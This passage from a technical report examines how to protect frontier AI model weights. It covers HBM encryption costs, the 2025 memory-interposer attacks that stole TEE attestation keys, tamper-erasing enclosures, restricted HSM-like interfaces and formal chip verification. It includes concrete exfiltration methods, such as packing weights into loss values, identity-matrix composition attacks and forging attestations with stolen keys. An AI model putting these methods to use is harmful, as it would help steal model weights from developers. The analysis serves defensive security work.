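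Counter mode removes the repetition. The engine keeps a counter for each block of memory and raises it at every write. It encrypts the address and counter to make a pad, and combines the pad with the data using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that flips a data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key, address, counter)

The same data now produces a new ciphertext at every write. The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it does, an attacker can take the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts to get the exclusive-or of the two pieces of data, which shows how they differ.

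Encryption alone doesn't stop anyone from changing the data. In counter mode, flipping one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The engine therefore computes an integrity tag, a short code that depends on the key, the address and the ciphertext, and stores it beside the data. When the processor reads the block, the engine recomputes the tag and stops if it differs from the stored one.

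A tag made this way still allows replay. Suppose an address holds a list of approved operations, and the developer removes one because it has a flaw. An attacker who recorded the old ciphertext and tag can write both back, and the engine will accept the old list because the two match. To prevent this, the engine includes the counter when it computes the tag, so the old tag doesn't match the current counter.

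There are too many counters to keep on the processor, but if they sit in the same memory as the data, the attacker can restore the old counter along with the old data and tag. Designers solve this with an integrity tree. Each group of counters has its own tag and counter, these new counters are grouped and protected in the same way, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the processor. To restore an old block undetected, the attacker would have to change that value.

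The tree adds substantial overhead. Yang and Jog note that Intel's original SGX, the TEE on its consumer processors, set aside 25 percent of its protected memory for tags, counters and the tree, and it protected only about 128 megabytes. Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to servers to protect far more memory. The server version still used the memory address in its encryption but had no counter that changed with each write, which later made it vulnerable to inexpensive attacks.

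Protecting model weights may take less overhead. During inference, the accelerator writes the weights once and then only reads them, so a single version number kept on the processor could replace billions of counters. Training normally changes all the weights at each step, so the step number could serve as the version number. Designers could then reserve the full tree for code, command queues and other small, frequently changing data. These data need the strongest protection anyway, because an attacker who can alter the accelerator's code can make it output the weights.

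### What encrypting HBM would cost

Suppose one AES engine handles 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1.5 gigahertz, or 24 gigabytes per second. A Blackwell GPU reads its HBM at about 8 terabytes per second, so it would need about 333 engines to keep up. CRN Asia gives the total HBM bandwidth of a 72-GPU Rubin rack as 1.6 petabytes per second, or about 22.2 terabytes per second for each GPU, so each would need about 926 engines.

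Storing an 8-byte tag with every 64 bytes of data takes 12.5 percent more memory. A chip's memory is fixed, so the tags leave less room for weights.

| | Blackwell GPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 22.2 TB/s |
| AES engines needed at 24 GB/s each | 333 | 926 |
| HBM capacity | about 192 GB | about 288 GB |
| Left for data after 8-byte tags per 64 bytes | about 171 GB | about 256 GB |
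| Extra power for each picojoule spent per bit | 64 W | 178 W |

Reading the tags also takes up bandwidth. If the chip fetches a tag with every block, a Rubin GPU has about 19.8 terabytes per second left for data, a loss of 11 percent. Larger blocks reduce both the storage and the bandwidth that tags use. With one tag per 512 bytes, the extra storage falls to 1.6 percent. The chip then has to fetch all 512 bytes to check any of them, but this matters little for weights, which it reads in long runs.

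Encryption adds little delay. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, so an engine that completes one round per cycle needs about 9 nanoseconds. A GPU already waits hundreds of nanoseconds for data from HBM. In counter mode, the engine can prepare the pad during that wait if it already has the counter.

"Prohibitive" looks too strong on these figures. Encryption without tags would use chip area and power but almost no memory, and tags on large blocks would use another percent or two of memory. Power is hardest to estimate because it depends on the encryption engines' efficiency. At one picojoule per bit, they would use 178 watts in each Rubin GPU at full bandwidth, so a developer with a fixed electricity supply would have to run fewer GPUs.

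The encryption engines are a mature product. Rambus' *Inline Memory Encryption IP* describes a design that chip companies can license today, with AES-XTS, integrity protection and a 128-bit interface, the same 16 bytes per cycle as in the calculation above. The remaining engineering work is to fit hundreds of these engines around HBM, keep them all supplied at full speed and choose a mode that resists replay. This has to happen before the chip design is final, since nobody can add the engines to a finished chip.

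NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives more detailed performance figures for confidential mode than the company's "up to 98%" claim. An eight-GPU B300 server running Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, lost between 1 and 7.5 percent of its throughput. B300 is a Blackwell chip, so these losses probably don't include HBM encryption, which would reduce throughput further.

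### Cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the encrypted memory of server CPUs. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the interposers in the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | What the researchers broke |
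|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX; they extracted a key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP; they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |

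WireTap extracted the signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The equipment for *TEE.fail* cost under $1,000, and much of it is available secondhand. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the machine's operating system kernel. That requirement is little reassurance, because confidential computing is supposed to work even when the operating system is hostile.

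*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending TEEs against physical attack, attributes these attacks to encryption that turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. The older consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Fixing the problem in servers requires changing the encryption engine inside the CPU, so a software update can't repair machines already installed.

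Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory. An attacker who has the key can forge an attestation for an ordinary, unprotected computer. A key service that accepts the forgery will send the attacker the decryption key for the weights, which gives them the whole model without opening a GPU.

GPUs are affected because NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell systems depend on the CPU's TEE. TEE.fail showed that GPU work could run outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. Encrypting HBM would not have prevented this, because the weakness was in the CPU's memory. The attack is a strong argument for designs like Ascend-CC, in which the key service communicates directly with the accelerator and a stolen CPU key cannot be used to obtain the weights. Removing the CPU from the trusted components should take priority over encrypting HBM.

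Neither Intel nor AMD promised fixes. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

NVIDIA's threat model includes some physical attacks that the CPU vendors exclude. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope, exclude only "sophisticated" ones, and aim to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU vendor to encrypt the DDR memory in these systems, and the CPU vendors exclude interposers. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's document could reasonably believe that the system resists an attack that neither Intel nor AMD intends to stop. NVIDIA could close this gap in Rubin because it makes the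 CPU. It would need to encrypt the 54 terabytes of CPU memory that sit outside the GPU packages in Rubin's rack, with ciphertext that changes on every write.

The vendors' position is defensible for most customers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in a tightly guarded data center are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install the device by hand. An SL5 facility would have guards, inspections and a rule against working alone. But RAND's requirements for SL4 already include a TEE with protection against physical attack, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. The SL5 attacker can also bribe technicians or tamper with servers before delivery, and replacing 20 failed chips a day gives people a legitimate reason to open servers many times a day.

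One response is to have someone vouch for each machine's location and physical condition, and to have the key service check that statement along with the hardware's signature. According to the Ethereum forum post, before 2025 one could treat a valid attestation as evidence that nobody had physically tampered with the machine. That evidence now has to come from elsewhere. Having someone vouch for the machines is only a partial answer for SL5, because it again requires trusting the people who run and inspect the data center.

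*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, that uses only software and needs no physical access. The attack gave the researchers control of the chip's security processor and let them extract the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with the seed can sign attestations for any firmware version, so the machine can appear fully patched when it isn't. A developer would have to stop accepting the affected processors, even in a physically secure building.

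### Rowhammer and leakage through power and timing

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows, which the program has no permission to change. Researchers demonstrated such an attack, called GPUHammer, on a GPU with GDDR6, the memory used in graphics cards and workstations. Yang and Jog found no publicly known Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of server GPUs, and they note that HBM's refresh and error-correction mechanisms, together with confidential mode, make such an attack harder.

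Defenses can create new problems. Nazaraliyev (2025) used refresh management, a Rowhammer defense that briefly blocks access to memory, to slow other programs on the same GPU by more than 4.8 times on average. HBM4 adds a more targeted form of refresh management.

Rowhammer is mainly a sabotage risk for weights, since flipping bits damages a model but doesn't copy it. Integrity tags would detect the change. The SL5 draft's rule that accelerators run only signed code also helps, because a Rowhammer attacker has to run a program that accesses memory in an unusual pattern.

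Memory encryption does not close side channels, so an attacker can still see when the chip reads memory and how much power it draws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent analysis of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the host can see the commands that wipe GPU memory, and that the signals marking their completion are unprotected. These details alone reveal little about the weights, but a patient attacker may learn more by combining them with timing.

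Power measurements are more dangerous to keys than to weights. A 256-bit key is tiny, and an attacker who recovers it may be able to decrypt everything else. Recovering terabytes of weights from power fluctuations would take far more measurement. Designers should therefore put the most effort into protecting the small circuits that handle keys. Rambus offers chip designers memory-encryption engines with protection against power analysis. The SL5 draft also requires shielded racks to contain electromagnetic emissions.

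### Enclosures that erase their keys

The standard example of a device that defends itself against physical attack is the IBM 4758, a security card for servers that IBM introduced in the late 1990s. It contained a small processor and a few megabytes of memory. IBM wrapped the circuit board in a flexible sheet printed with fine conductive lines and set the package in resin. Drilling, cutting or peeling the sheet would break a line or connect two of them.

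A battery kept the detection circuits running when the card was unplugged. Other sensors detected abnormal voltage, cold that could make memory hold its contents after the power went off, and X-rays that could lock bits in place. If any sensor triggered, the card erased its keys within a fraction of a second. The protection started at the factory, so it also covered shipping. IBM has kept the same basic approach in successors such as the 4769 and 4770, which protect keys in its mainframes.

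In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without touching the enclosure. They found a sequence of permitted commands that made its software reveal the keys, and one insider with ordinary privileges could have used it. This was a composition attack, and the SL5 draft identifies the same kind of weakness in current accelerators. Even a perfect enclosure around an AI chip would not prevent such an attack if the chip accepted a similar sequence of commands.

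In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues extend tamper protection beyond the root of trust to the processor cores and the accelerator's memory. They leave the choice of sensors to a risk assessment and suggest erasing sensitive data as one possible response to tampering. They also ask chip makers to use anti-tamper measures during design and manufacture.

Erasure works much better if the HBM is encrypted. A security card has to destroy only a few dozen bytes, but a Rubin GPU with unencrypted weights has to overwrite about 288 gigabytes, which would take about 13 milliseconds at full bandwidth. That is fast enough while the chip is running, but an intruder who cuts the power first stops the overwriting, and the memory cells keep their charge for a while. With encrypted HBM, a small battery-backed circuit can make all 288 gigabytes unreadable by erasing one 32-byte key. This may be the best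 reason to encrypt HBM, and it applies even if probing a running package turns out to be as difficult as vendors assume.

A newer type of enclosure needs no battery. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building enforceable rules into AI chips, cites work on enclosures that derive a key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in their material. Drilling a hole changes the material, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. This suits equipment stored unpowered in a warehouse, but a running chip has already loaded the key and therefore still needs tamper sensors.

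### Sealing a chip that draws a kilowatt

Heat is the main obstacle to doing the same for accelerators. The 4758 plugged into a slot that supplied at most 25 watts, so its heat could escape through the resin and the metal case. NVIDIA tested its B300 with a power limit of 1,100 watts per GPU, 44 times as much. A chip like that needs a liquid-cooled metal plate pressed against it.

The smallest enclosure would surround only the GPU package. Sensor lines could run through the board beneath the chip and around its sides, but the top has to carry away the heat. A sensor layer there would add thermal resistance, and at 1,100 watts each additional 0.01°C per watt makes the chip 11°C hotter. The alternative is to treat the cold plate as part of the barrier and detect any attempt to remove or drill through it. Either way, thousands of power and data connections have to enter from below.

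An enclosure around a whole server or rack doesn't interfere with the cooling of each chip. It also protects more than the GPU, including the CPU's memory modules, so it would have made the 2025 interposer attacks much harder. But it needs openings for coolant pipes, power cables and network cables, and each opening is a possible path for a probe. Also, the more equipment an enclosure contains, the more often someone needs to open it.

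Opening the enclosure for a repair would erase the keys. The operator could reload the weights from encrypted storage, but the equipment would be out of service until someone inspected, resealed and re-enrolled it. False alarms would have the same effect. If each of 500 racks had one false alarm every five years, the cluster would have about two a week, and each would remove 72 GPUs from a training run without warning. Sensors would have to tolerate pump vibration and rapid temperature swings and still detect slow, careful drilling.

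Enclosing each package separately would reduce the disruption, because a technician could replace one sealed unit while the rest kept running. The operator would then have to decide what to do with the failed units, more than 7,000 a year at 20 a day. Manufacturers normally want failed chips back to find out why they failed. An SL5 operator might instead have to destroy them or run its own diagnostic laboratory inside the guarded area.

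In a small but useful first project, engineers could enclose one liquid-cooled accelerator that has encrypted memory, run it at full power for several months to count the false alarms, and then have a specialist laboratory try to extract the weights. The same laboratory could try to read the HBM of an unmodified GPU to measure the cost of such an attack, since the memory's safety is currently only assumed.

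## Hardware that runs a model but cannot release its weights

The Cambridge attack on the IBM 4758 extracted the card's keys through a series of permitted commands. The HSM-like device that RAND proposed for SL5 could fail in the same way, so its security depends on which requests it accepts.

### From keys to weights

A certificate authority signs certificates with a private key held in a hardware security module (HSM). Its server sends the module a short digest of each certificate, and the module returns only the signature. An intruder who takes over the server can request fraudulent signatures, but only until someone notices, because the key never leaves the module. If a module held a model's weights, an intruder could likewise query the model while the access lasted but couldn't copy the weights. RAND considers such a module far more robust than the other approaches in its report, though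 it wouldn't prevent misuse of the permitted requests.

RAND proposes that the module's hardware enforce the limits on what the module can do, rather than relying only on a check for signed software. Those limits would have to be tight enough that all the requests a module handles in its lifetime don't together reveal the weights.

Size is the most obvious difficulty. A 256-bit key fills 32 bytes, while two terabytes of weights are about 60 billion times larger. A model of that size needs at least seven GPUs, so the module would be a server or a rack. Operators also need many copies of a popular model, and more when demand rises. They can copy keys between ordinary hardware security modules (HSMs) by encrypting them so that only the receiving module can decrypt them. A command to copy weights this way would be the device's most dangerous command, because an attacker who passed off an ordinary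 computer as a second module would receive the whole model. RAND left open whether and how to allow such copying.

A hardware security module's commands can stay the same for years, but AI researchers change their code daily. At SL4, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code people use to access the weights, so that several people can check it for malicious changes. A researcher used to trying ten versions of that code in an afternoon would have to wait at least a day for each to be approved.

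Cryptographers design signature schemes so that even billions of signatures reveal nothing useful about the key. Neural networks lack this property, so a model's answers can carry information about its weights.

### Interfaces that look harmless

Under RAND's security levels, even authorized staff may not read the weights directly at SL3 or above. A developer can instead give staff a few functions that its security team has certified as hard to abuse, let them run any code behind a strict cap on output, or let them work freely on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

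The first option depends on the reviewers' judgment, and RAND gives two examples of functions they should reject. One returns the weight at a given position, which would be useful for debugging. Revealing one weight is harmless, but a script could call the function for every position, and at a million calls per second it would copy a trillion weights in less than 12 days.

The other function runs the model with any loss function the researcher supplies and returns the result. A loss function condenses the model's errors into one number, which training then tries to reduce. Some loss functions include a penalty on large weights, so they have a legitimate reason to read them. An engineer could write one that ignores the errors and returns the first weight, then the second, and so on. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, because models rounded that far still perform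 decently. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can hold six of these rounded weights exactly:

loss = w₁ + 16w₂ + 16²w₃ + 16³w₄ + 16⁴w₅ + 16⁵w₆

Here each w is a whole number from 0 to 15. The engineer would need only a sixth as many calls, and the theft would take about two days.

An interface can leak a model's weights even if none of its functions returns them. Much of a neural network consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to produce y = Wx. If x and y each have 10,000 entries, W has 100 million. Anyone who sees 10,000 linearly independent examples of x with the matching y can solve for every weight in W.

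In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used related algebra to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20 and with access only to the public interface. The attack, which RAND cites, did not recover the rest of either model. It is still a reason for caution about RAND's suggestion that a production interface could return either tokens or logits, the raw scores used to choose the next token, because returning only tokens gives an attacker much less information.

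RAND's proposed interface for fine-tuning exposes more. Its two functions are open only to trusted researchers. One accepts embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input, and returns the output of the final layer. The other accepts gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. If the model were a single layer y = Wx, a researcher could send a gradient with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, and receive a row of W. Real models have many nonlinear layers, which make extraction much harder, but RAND doesn't say how many requests would be safe.

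### Approved operations that combine into theft

At SL4, RAND requires the TEE to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Thiergart and colleagues apply the signing rule to the accelerator's firmware and to every kernel, or small program, that the accelerator runs. This stops an intruder from loading a program written to steal weights. It also creates a lot of work. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much outside code.

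Signed code can still leak through a composition attack, because the host normally chooses the order of the kernels and tells each one where to find its data. Multiplying any matrix by the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, leaves it unchanged:

W × I = W

A hostile host could submit the identity matrix as a user's input, use the approved multiplication kernel to multiply it by a block of weights, and then run the approved kernel that returns results. Both kernels have valid signatures, but the result is a copy of the weights. Encrypting the result doesn't help if the attacker is also posing as the user who will decrypt it.

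Dhar and colleagues describe an even simpler attack. The host gives the accelerator the model's memory address as the location for the output, then copies the model from that address as if it were the output.

### Checking the sequence or fusing the programs

Ascend-CC's firmware checks the whole sequence of kernels with two cryptographic codes. The developer supplies one, which covers the kernels in their approved order, and the user's software supplies the other, which covers the addresses where the host loaded them. The firmware recomputes both codes and stops if either differs. The host also cannot copy out any memory that it filled itself, so it can retrieve only the region reserved for output.

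Dhar and colleagues' published protocol authenticates the kernels and their locations, but its list of authenticated values doesn't include the addresses of the data each kernel reads. A commercial version should authenticate those addresses too. Otherwise a host might run the kernels in the approved order but direct an approved multiplication to the wrong matrix.

If the developer instead fuses many kernels into one verified program, the host can start the program but can't rearrange the steps inside it. The research design for Graphcore's accelerator took this furthest, compiling a whole model into a single encrypted program in a clean-room environment.

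Verification is hard because a useful answer has to depend on the weights, so engineers can't prove that the output is independent of them. They have to prove that the program computes the approved function and writes nothing else where the host can read it. Researchers have begun to automate such checks. Honeycomb, a 2023 system that Dhar and colleagues compare with their own, analyzes programs for AMD GPUs before allowing them to run.

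| | Checking the task sequence | Fused, verified programs |
|---|---|---|
| Security depends on | Firmware that checks every kernel, its order and its data addresses | Verification of each program, alone and in combination with the others |
| Flexibility | Kernels are reusable, but each new sequence needs approval | Each change means rebuilding and verifying a large program |
| Help from the chip maker | Essential, because the firmware must change | Less, but the chip must still reject unsigned programs |
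| Maturity | Prototype on one Huawei accelerator | Proposed for SL5, with related research prototypes |

Fused programs only partly remove the need for the vendor's cooperation, although Thiergart and colleagues present them as a way to avoid it. The accelerator still has to enforce the signing rule against a hostile host, and Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to verify code. A developer without influence over a chip maker could write the fused programs but couldn't fix that dependence.

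The best design is probably a hybrid in which the firmware checks a short sequence of large fused programs. This would give the firmware fewer steps to check and engineers fewer combinations of programs to rule out.

Neither method suits exploratory work. PyTorch, the software framework most AI researchers use, can compile a whole model before running it, or run each operation as soon as the researcher enters it. In the second, interactive mode, nobody can approve the full sequence of operations in advance because it isn't known yet.

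### Which work fits behind the interface

| Workload | What has to cross the interface | Could a restricted interface support it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Text in, text out | Yes, although current products fall short of SL5 |
| Fine-tuning | Examples in, measures of progress out | Partly, with a fixed loss function and the updates kept inside |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and scores in, the model's attempts out | Partly, if the training algorithm is fixed |
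| Pretraining | Huge amounts of data in, frequent changes of code and architecture | Not for experimental work |
| Interpretability | Internal activations, and often the weights | Only for a few fixed measurements |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights based on that score. If the task is to write a program, an ordinary computer outside the module can run the program and send back the score. The updated weights must also reach every accelerator that generates new attempts, which is harder. Modules would have to exchange weights throughout training, and RAND left open whether and how they should.

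Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. RAND notes that popular tools for this work give the user full access to the weights, so they don't fit any of the interfaces it permits. Showing only the activations (the numbers passing between layers) wouldn't protect the weights, because a thief can solve for a layer's weights from the activations going into and out of it. A module could offer approved measurements that return only a summary, such as how strongly a particular concept is active, but researchers often don't know in advance what they need to measure.

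After training a model on RAND's isolated network, staff would load the finished weights into modules there, and these would be the only devices allowed to carry the weights out. The modules would protect the copies in daily use, but a thief facing well-built modules would go after the training cluster, so guards and isolation would still have to protect the copy used for training.

A restricted interface may suit automated AI research better than this suggests. A model that plans experiments and writes code for them is doing inference, so it doesn't need access to its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a protected model could send high-level plans to less capable models elsewhere on the SL5 network, which would carry them out. Experiments on the protected model itself would still need deeper access.

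### Prototypes and products

The commercial designs closest to RAND's module are limited to inference. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running a developer's model on a customer's premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, approved users reach the model through a narrow web endpoint, the administrative ports are blocked, and the logs contain no prompts, responses, keys or model data.

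To a user, this behaves much like RAND's module, but the interface is software in a confidential virtual machine running a locked-down version of Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system. Starting at SL4, RAND wants the interface to use specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. NVIDIA's design also depends on the TEE in an Intel or AMD CPU, so it has the weaknesses that the 2025 memory attacks exposed. A version for software containers uses a much smaller operating system, which NVIDIA says reduces the attack surface, but it still relies on the CPU's TEE.

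Companies already use the underlying technology to protect weights during inference. NVIDIA names Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it on Blackwell GPUs, and the voice-AI company Deepgram, which works with the security firm Fortanix. These deployments are good evidence that inference through a restricted interface is practical for paying customers, but they provide little evidence about whether it would resist a state, since NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats it covers.

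Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's devices, offers a way to check the software behind such an interface. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes how Apple publishes every production build for inspection and how the user's device checks a server's attestation before accepting it. Apple built this to protect users' data, but an AI developer could use the same method to let outside experts search for ways to extract weights. Publishing the code might reveal details of the model's architecture, however.

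*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 design study, proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI accelerators, inside a secure enclosure. The design is meant to enforce rules on how people use AI chips, but this kind of processor could also check task sequences without trusting the host.

Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) starting with small government-backed pilot facilities that would support inference but not pretraining. In an emergency, these facilities could also house models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Moving a model into one would protect it only if no one had already stolen the weights and the developer destroyed every less secure copy.

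## Verifying that a chip matches its design

A device that refuses to release weights is only as trustworthy as its chips. A developer would want to know three things about them:

- whether the design is secure
- whether the factory built that design and added nothing
- whether the device in the rack is the one that passed inspection

Attestation alone can't settle any of these, because the chip being checked produces the signature. A chip can hold a genuine key and report its firmware accurately even if its design is flawed or someone at the factory has added a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious circuit). The chip's first boot code is also a weak point, because no earlier code has measured it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that malicious firmware could use this to hide itself. They suggest opening sample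 chips and scanning the memory that holds the boot code.

### Proving a design correct

Engineers write a chip's design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which defines what each circuit does on every clock cycle. They normally check it by simulation, running test programs and comparing the results with what the chip should do. This covers only the cases they think to run. Formal verification proves that a property holds in every case, but engineers must first state the property mathematically.

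For RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors, much of that work has already been done. Its official model is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets precisely. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) translates Sail specifications into hardware code and compares them with two versions of Ibex, a small RISC-V processor core. The comparison uses a model checker, a program that automatically searches for cases where the design's behavior differs from the specification. lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains Ibex, has since reproduced the proof for the standard version with open-source tools. The proof shows that, given equivalent inputs, Ibex and the specification produce the same memory operations in the same order, however long they run.

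Nobody can check an infinite run step by step, so the proof uses induction. *Design and Large Scale Formal Verification of Modern Embedded Microprocessors*, a set of talk slides, gives the central argument. Let sₙ be the chip's state before instruction n, and iₙ the input it receives. Let abs(s) be the matching state of the specification, which leaves out internal details such as half-finished instructions. The model checker proves that

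Spec(abs(sₙ), iₙ) = abs(sₙ₊₁)

Running the specification for one step therefore gives the state that the chip reaches. By induction, if the specification and the chip start in matching states, they still match after any number of instructions. A second result shows that matching states produce the same memory operations. The researchers also checked the induction in Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a proof it is given.

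Most of the labor goes into ruling out states that the chip can never reach. Suppose a three-bit counter goes from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0, and an engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 7. Induction fails at first because the model checker includes the case where the counter is at 6 and goes to 7 next, even though the real counter never reaches 6. To complete the proof, the engineer has to add a stronger fact, called an invariant, that the counter never exceeds 4.

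The Ibex proof has about 900 such properties, and a good machine can check them in under 45 minutes. Finding them took far longer. The talk *Formal Verification for Processor Cores* covers about three years of work on the project. That work uncovered one bug in standard Ibex, in the check on whether a program may fetch instructions from protected memory, and about 30 in a version extended with CHERI.

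lowRISC lists some caveats, mainly about instruction fetching, behavior that the specification leaves open, and the exact configuration of the core. The theorem also concerns which memory operations occur and in what order. It doesn't cover how long they take or how much power they draw, so a core could satisfy it and still leak a key through a side channel.

Extending this to a whole accelerator would be much harder. Ibex has tens of thousands of logic gates, a three-stage pipeline, no cache and no virtual memory. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, with thousands of operations competing for shared memory at any moment. Ploix and colleagues considered a complete proof realistic because Ibex is small and simple, and they expect that most of their invariants won't carry over to other designs. NVIDIA's GPUs also have no public equivalent of the RISC-V specification, so outsiders wouldn't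 know what to prove.

To keep the weights secret, a developer can focus on verifying the root of trust, the circuits that control access to memory, the encryption engines and the lock on the debugging port, without proving that every multiplication is correct. Chip companies can do this kind of work. Apple, for example, has used formal verification in chip development for over 15 years, including on the circuit that performs its public-key cryptography. Baker and colleagues note that progress in AI could make such proofs cheaper. AI looks well suited to searching for invariants, because a model checker can test each guess automatically.

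### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that uses Ibex as its main processor. Its first design, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. Production started in February 2025, and the chip has shipped in Chromebooks since March 2026. In *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Google also said it expected to put the chip in its data centers later that year.

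More than 40,000 tests run on the OpenTitan design every night. They exercise over 90 percent of the code and of the behaviors that engineers planned to test, which is a high standard for simulation but falls well short of a proof. Even the defenses inside the Ibex processor are checked partly by simulation. According to the Ibex documentation's *Verification Stages*, formal verification covers the detection of glitches in the processor's registers, while simulation tests cover several other defenses.

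Caliptra is a block that chip designers build into larger data center chips. This makes it closer to what an accelerator needs, since the SL5 draft requires an integrated root of trust. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners. That doesn't establish which NVIDIA accelerators contain Caliptra, so a buyer would have to ask. OpenTitan's Darjeeling design is also meant for use inside larger chips. In October 2025 the chip company Rivos announced that it had securely loaded keys into a root of trust based on Darjeeling.

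Open code lets outsiders look for flaws, and they keep finding them. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a related firmware project. The agents received a description of what each project is supposed to protect, and tried to reproduce each suspected flaw with the project's own tests. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably lower, since 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware. Some of the findings were absent safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with another capability, such as physical access.

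Five of the findings were in Earl Grey's hardware design. The scan cost $146 and covered the top level of the chip, which connects its components and contains parts such as the flash memory controller. The proof about Ibex doesn't cover any of this, so a chip can contain a proven processor and still be insecure because of the circuits around it. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details until the projects could fix the bugs, but nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon or the boot ROM of a chip already sold.

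The number of bugs the agents find is also a poor guide to how many remain. In a separate test on Caliptra firmware, they found 10 of 34 known bugs with one Gemini model and 17 with a stronger one. One earlier Caliptra bug resembled the attack on the IBM 4758. The firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address supplied, which could let the caller read or write memory it shouldn't reach.

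Some weaknesses only show up in physical tests. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked Caliptra's hardware for post-quantum signatures by analyzing its power use. Caliptra 2.1, released that October, includes a new version of this hardware with countermeasures against side channels. Specialists at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC examined OpenTitan more broadly, trying to extract keys through side channels and disrupt the chip with lasers. They tested both engineering samples and production chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. The evaluation was not entirely independent, since the institute worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has since joined the project as its testing partner. It still gives buyers much more information than they usually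 get about a closed chip.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Even a perfect chip design can't protect model weights if the factory builds a different chip. Most chip companies send a layout file to an outside manufacturer, and someone could alter the file on the way or at the factory. To check for this, inspectors have to confirm that the chip matches the layout and that the layout matches the design. Baker and colleagues list automatically checking a scanned layout against the original hardware code as an open research problem.

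*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known public test of checking chips against their layout files. The test used four chips with progressively smaller features. One team secretly made ten changes to each layout file, so that the chip appeared to contain four extra logic cells (small standard circuits, such as one that computes AND) and six replaced ones. Another team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file. Altering the files was much cheaper than altering the chips, and either would create the differences that the software had to find.

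| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Area imaged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours |

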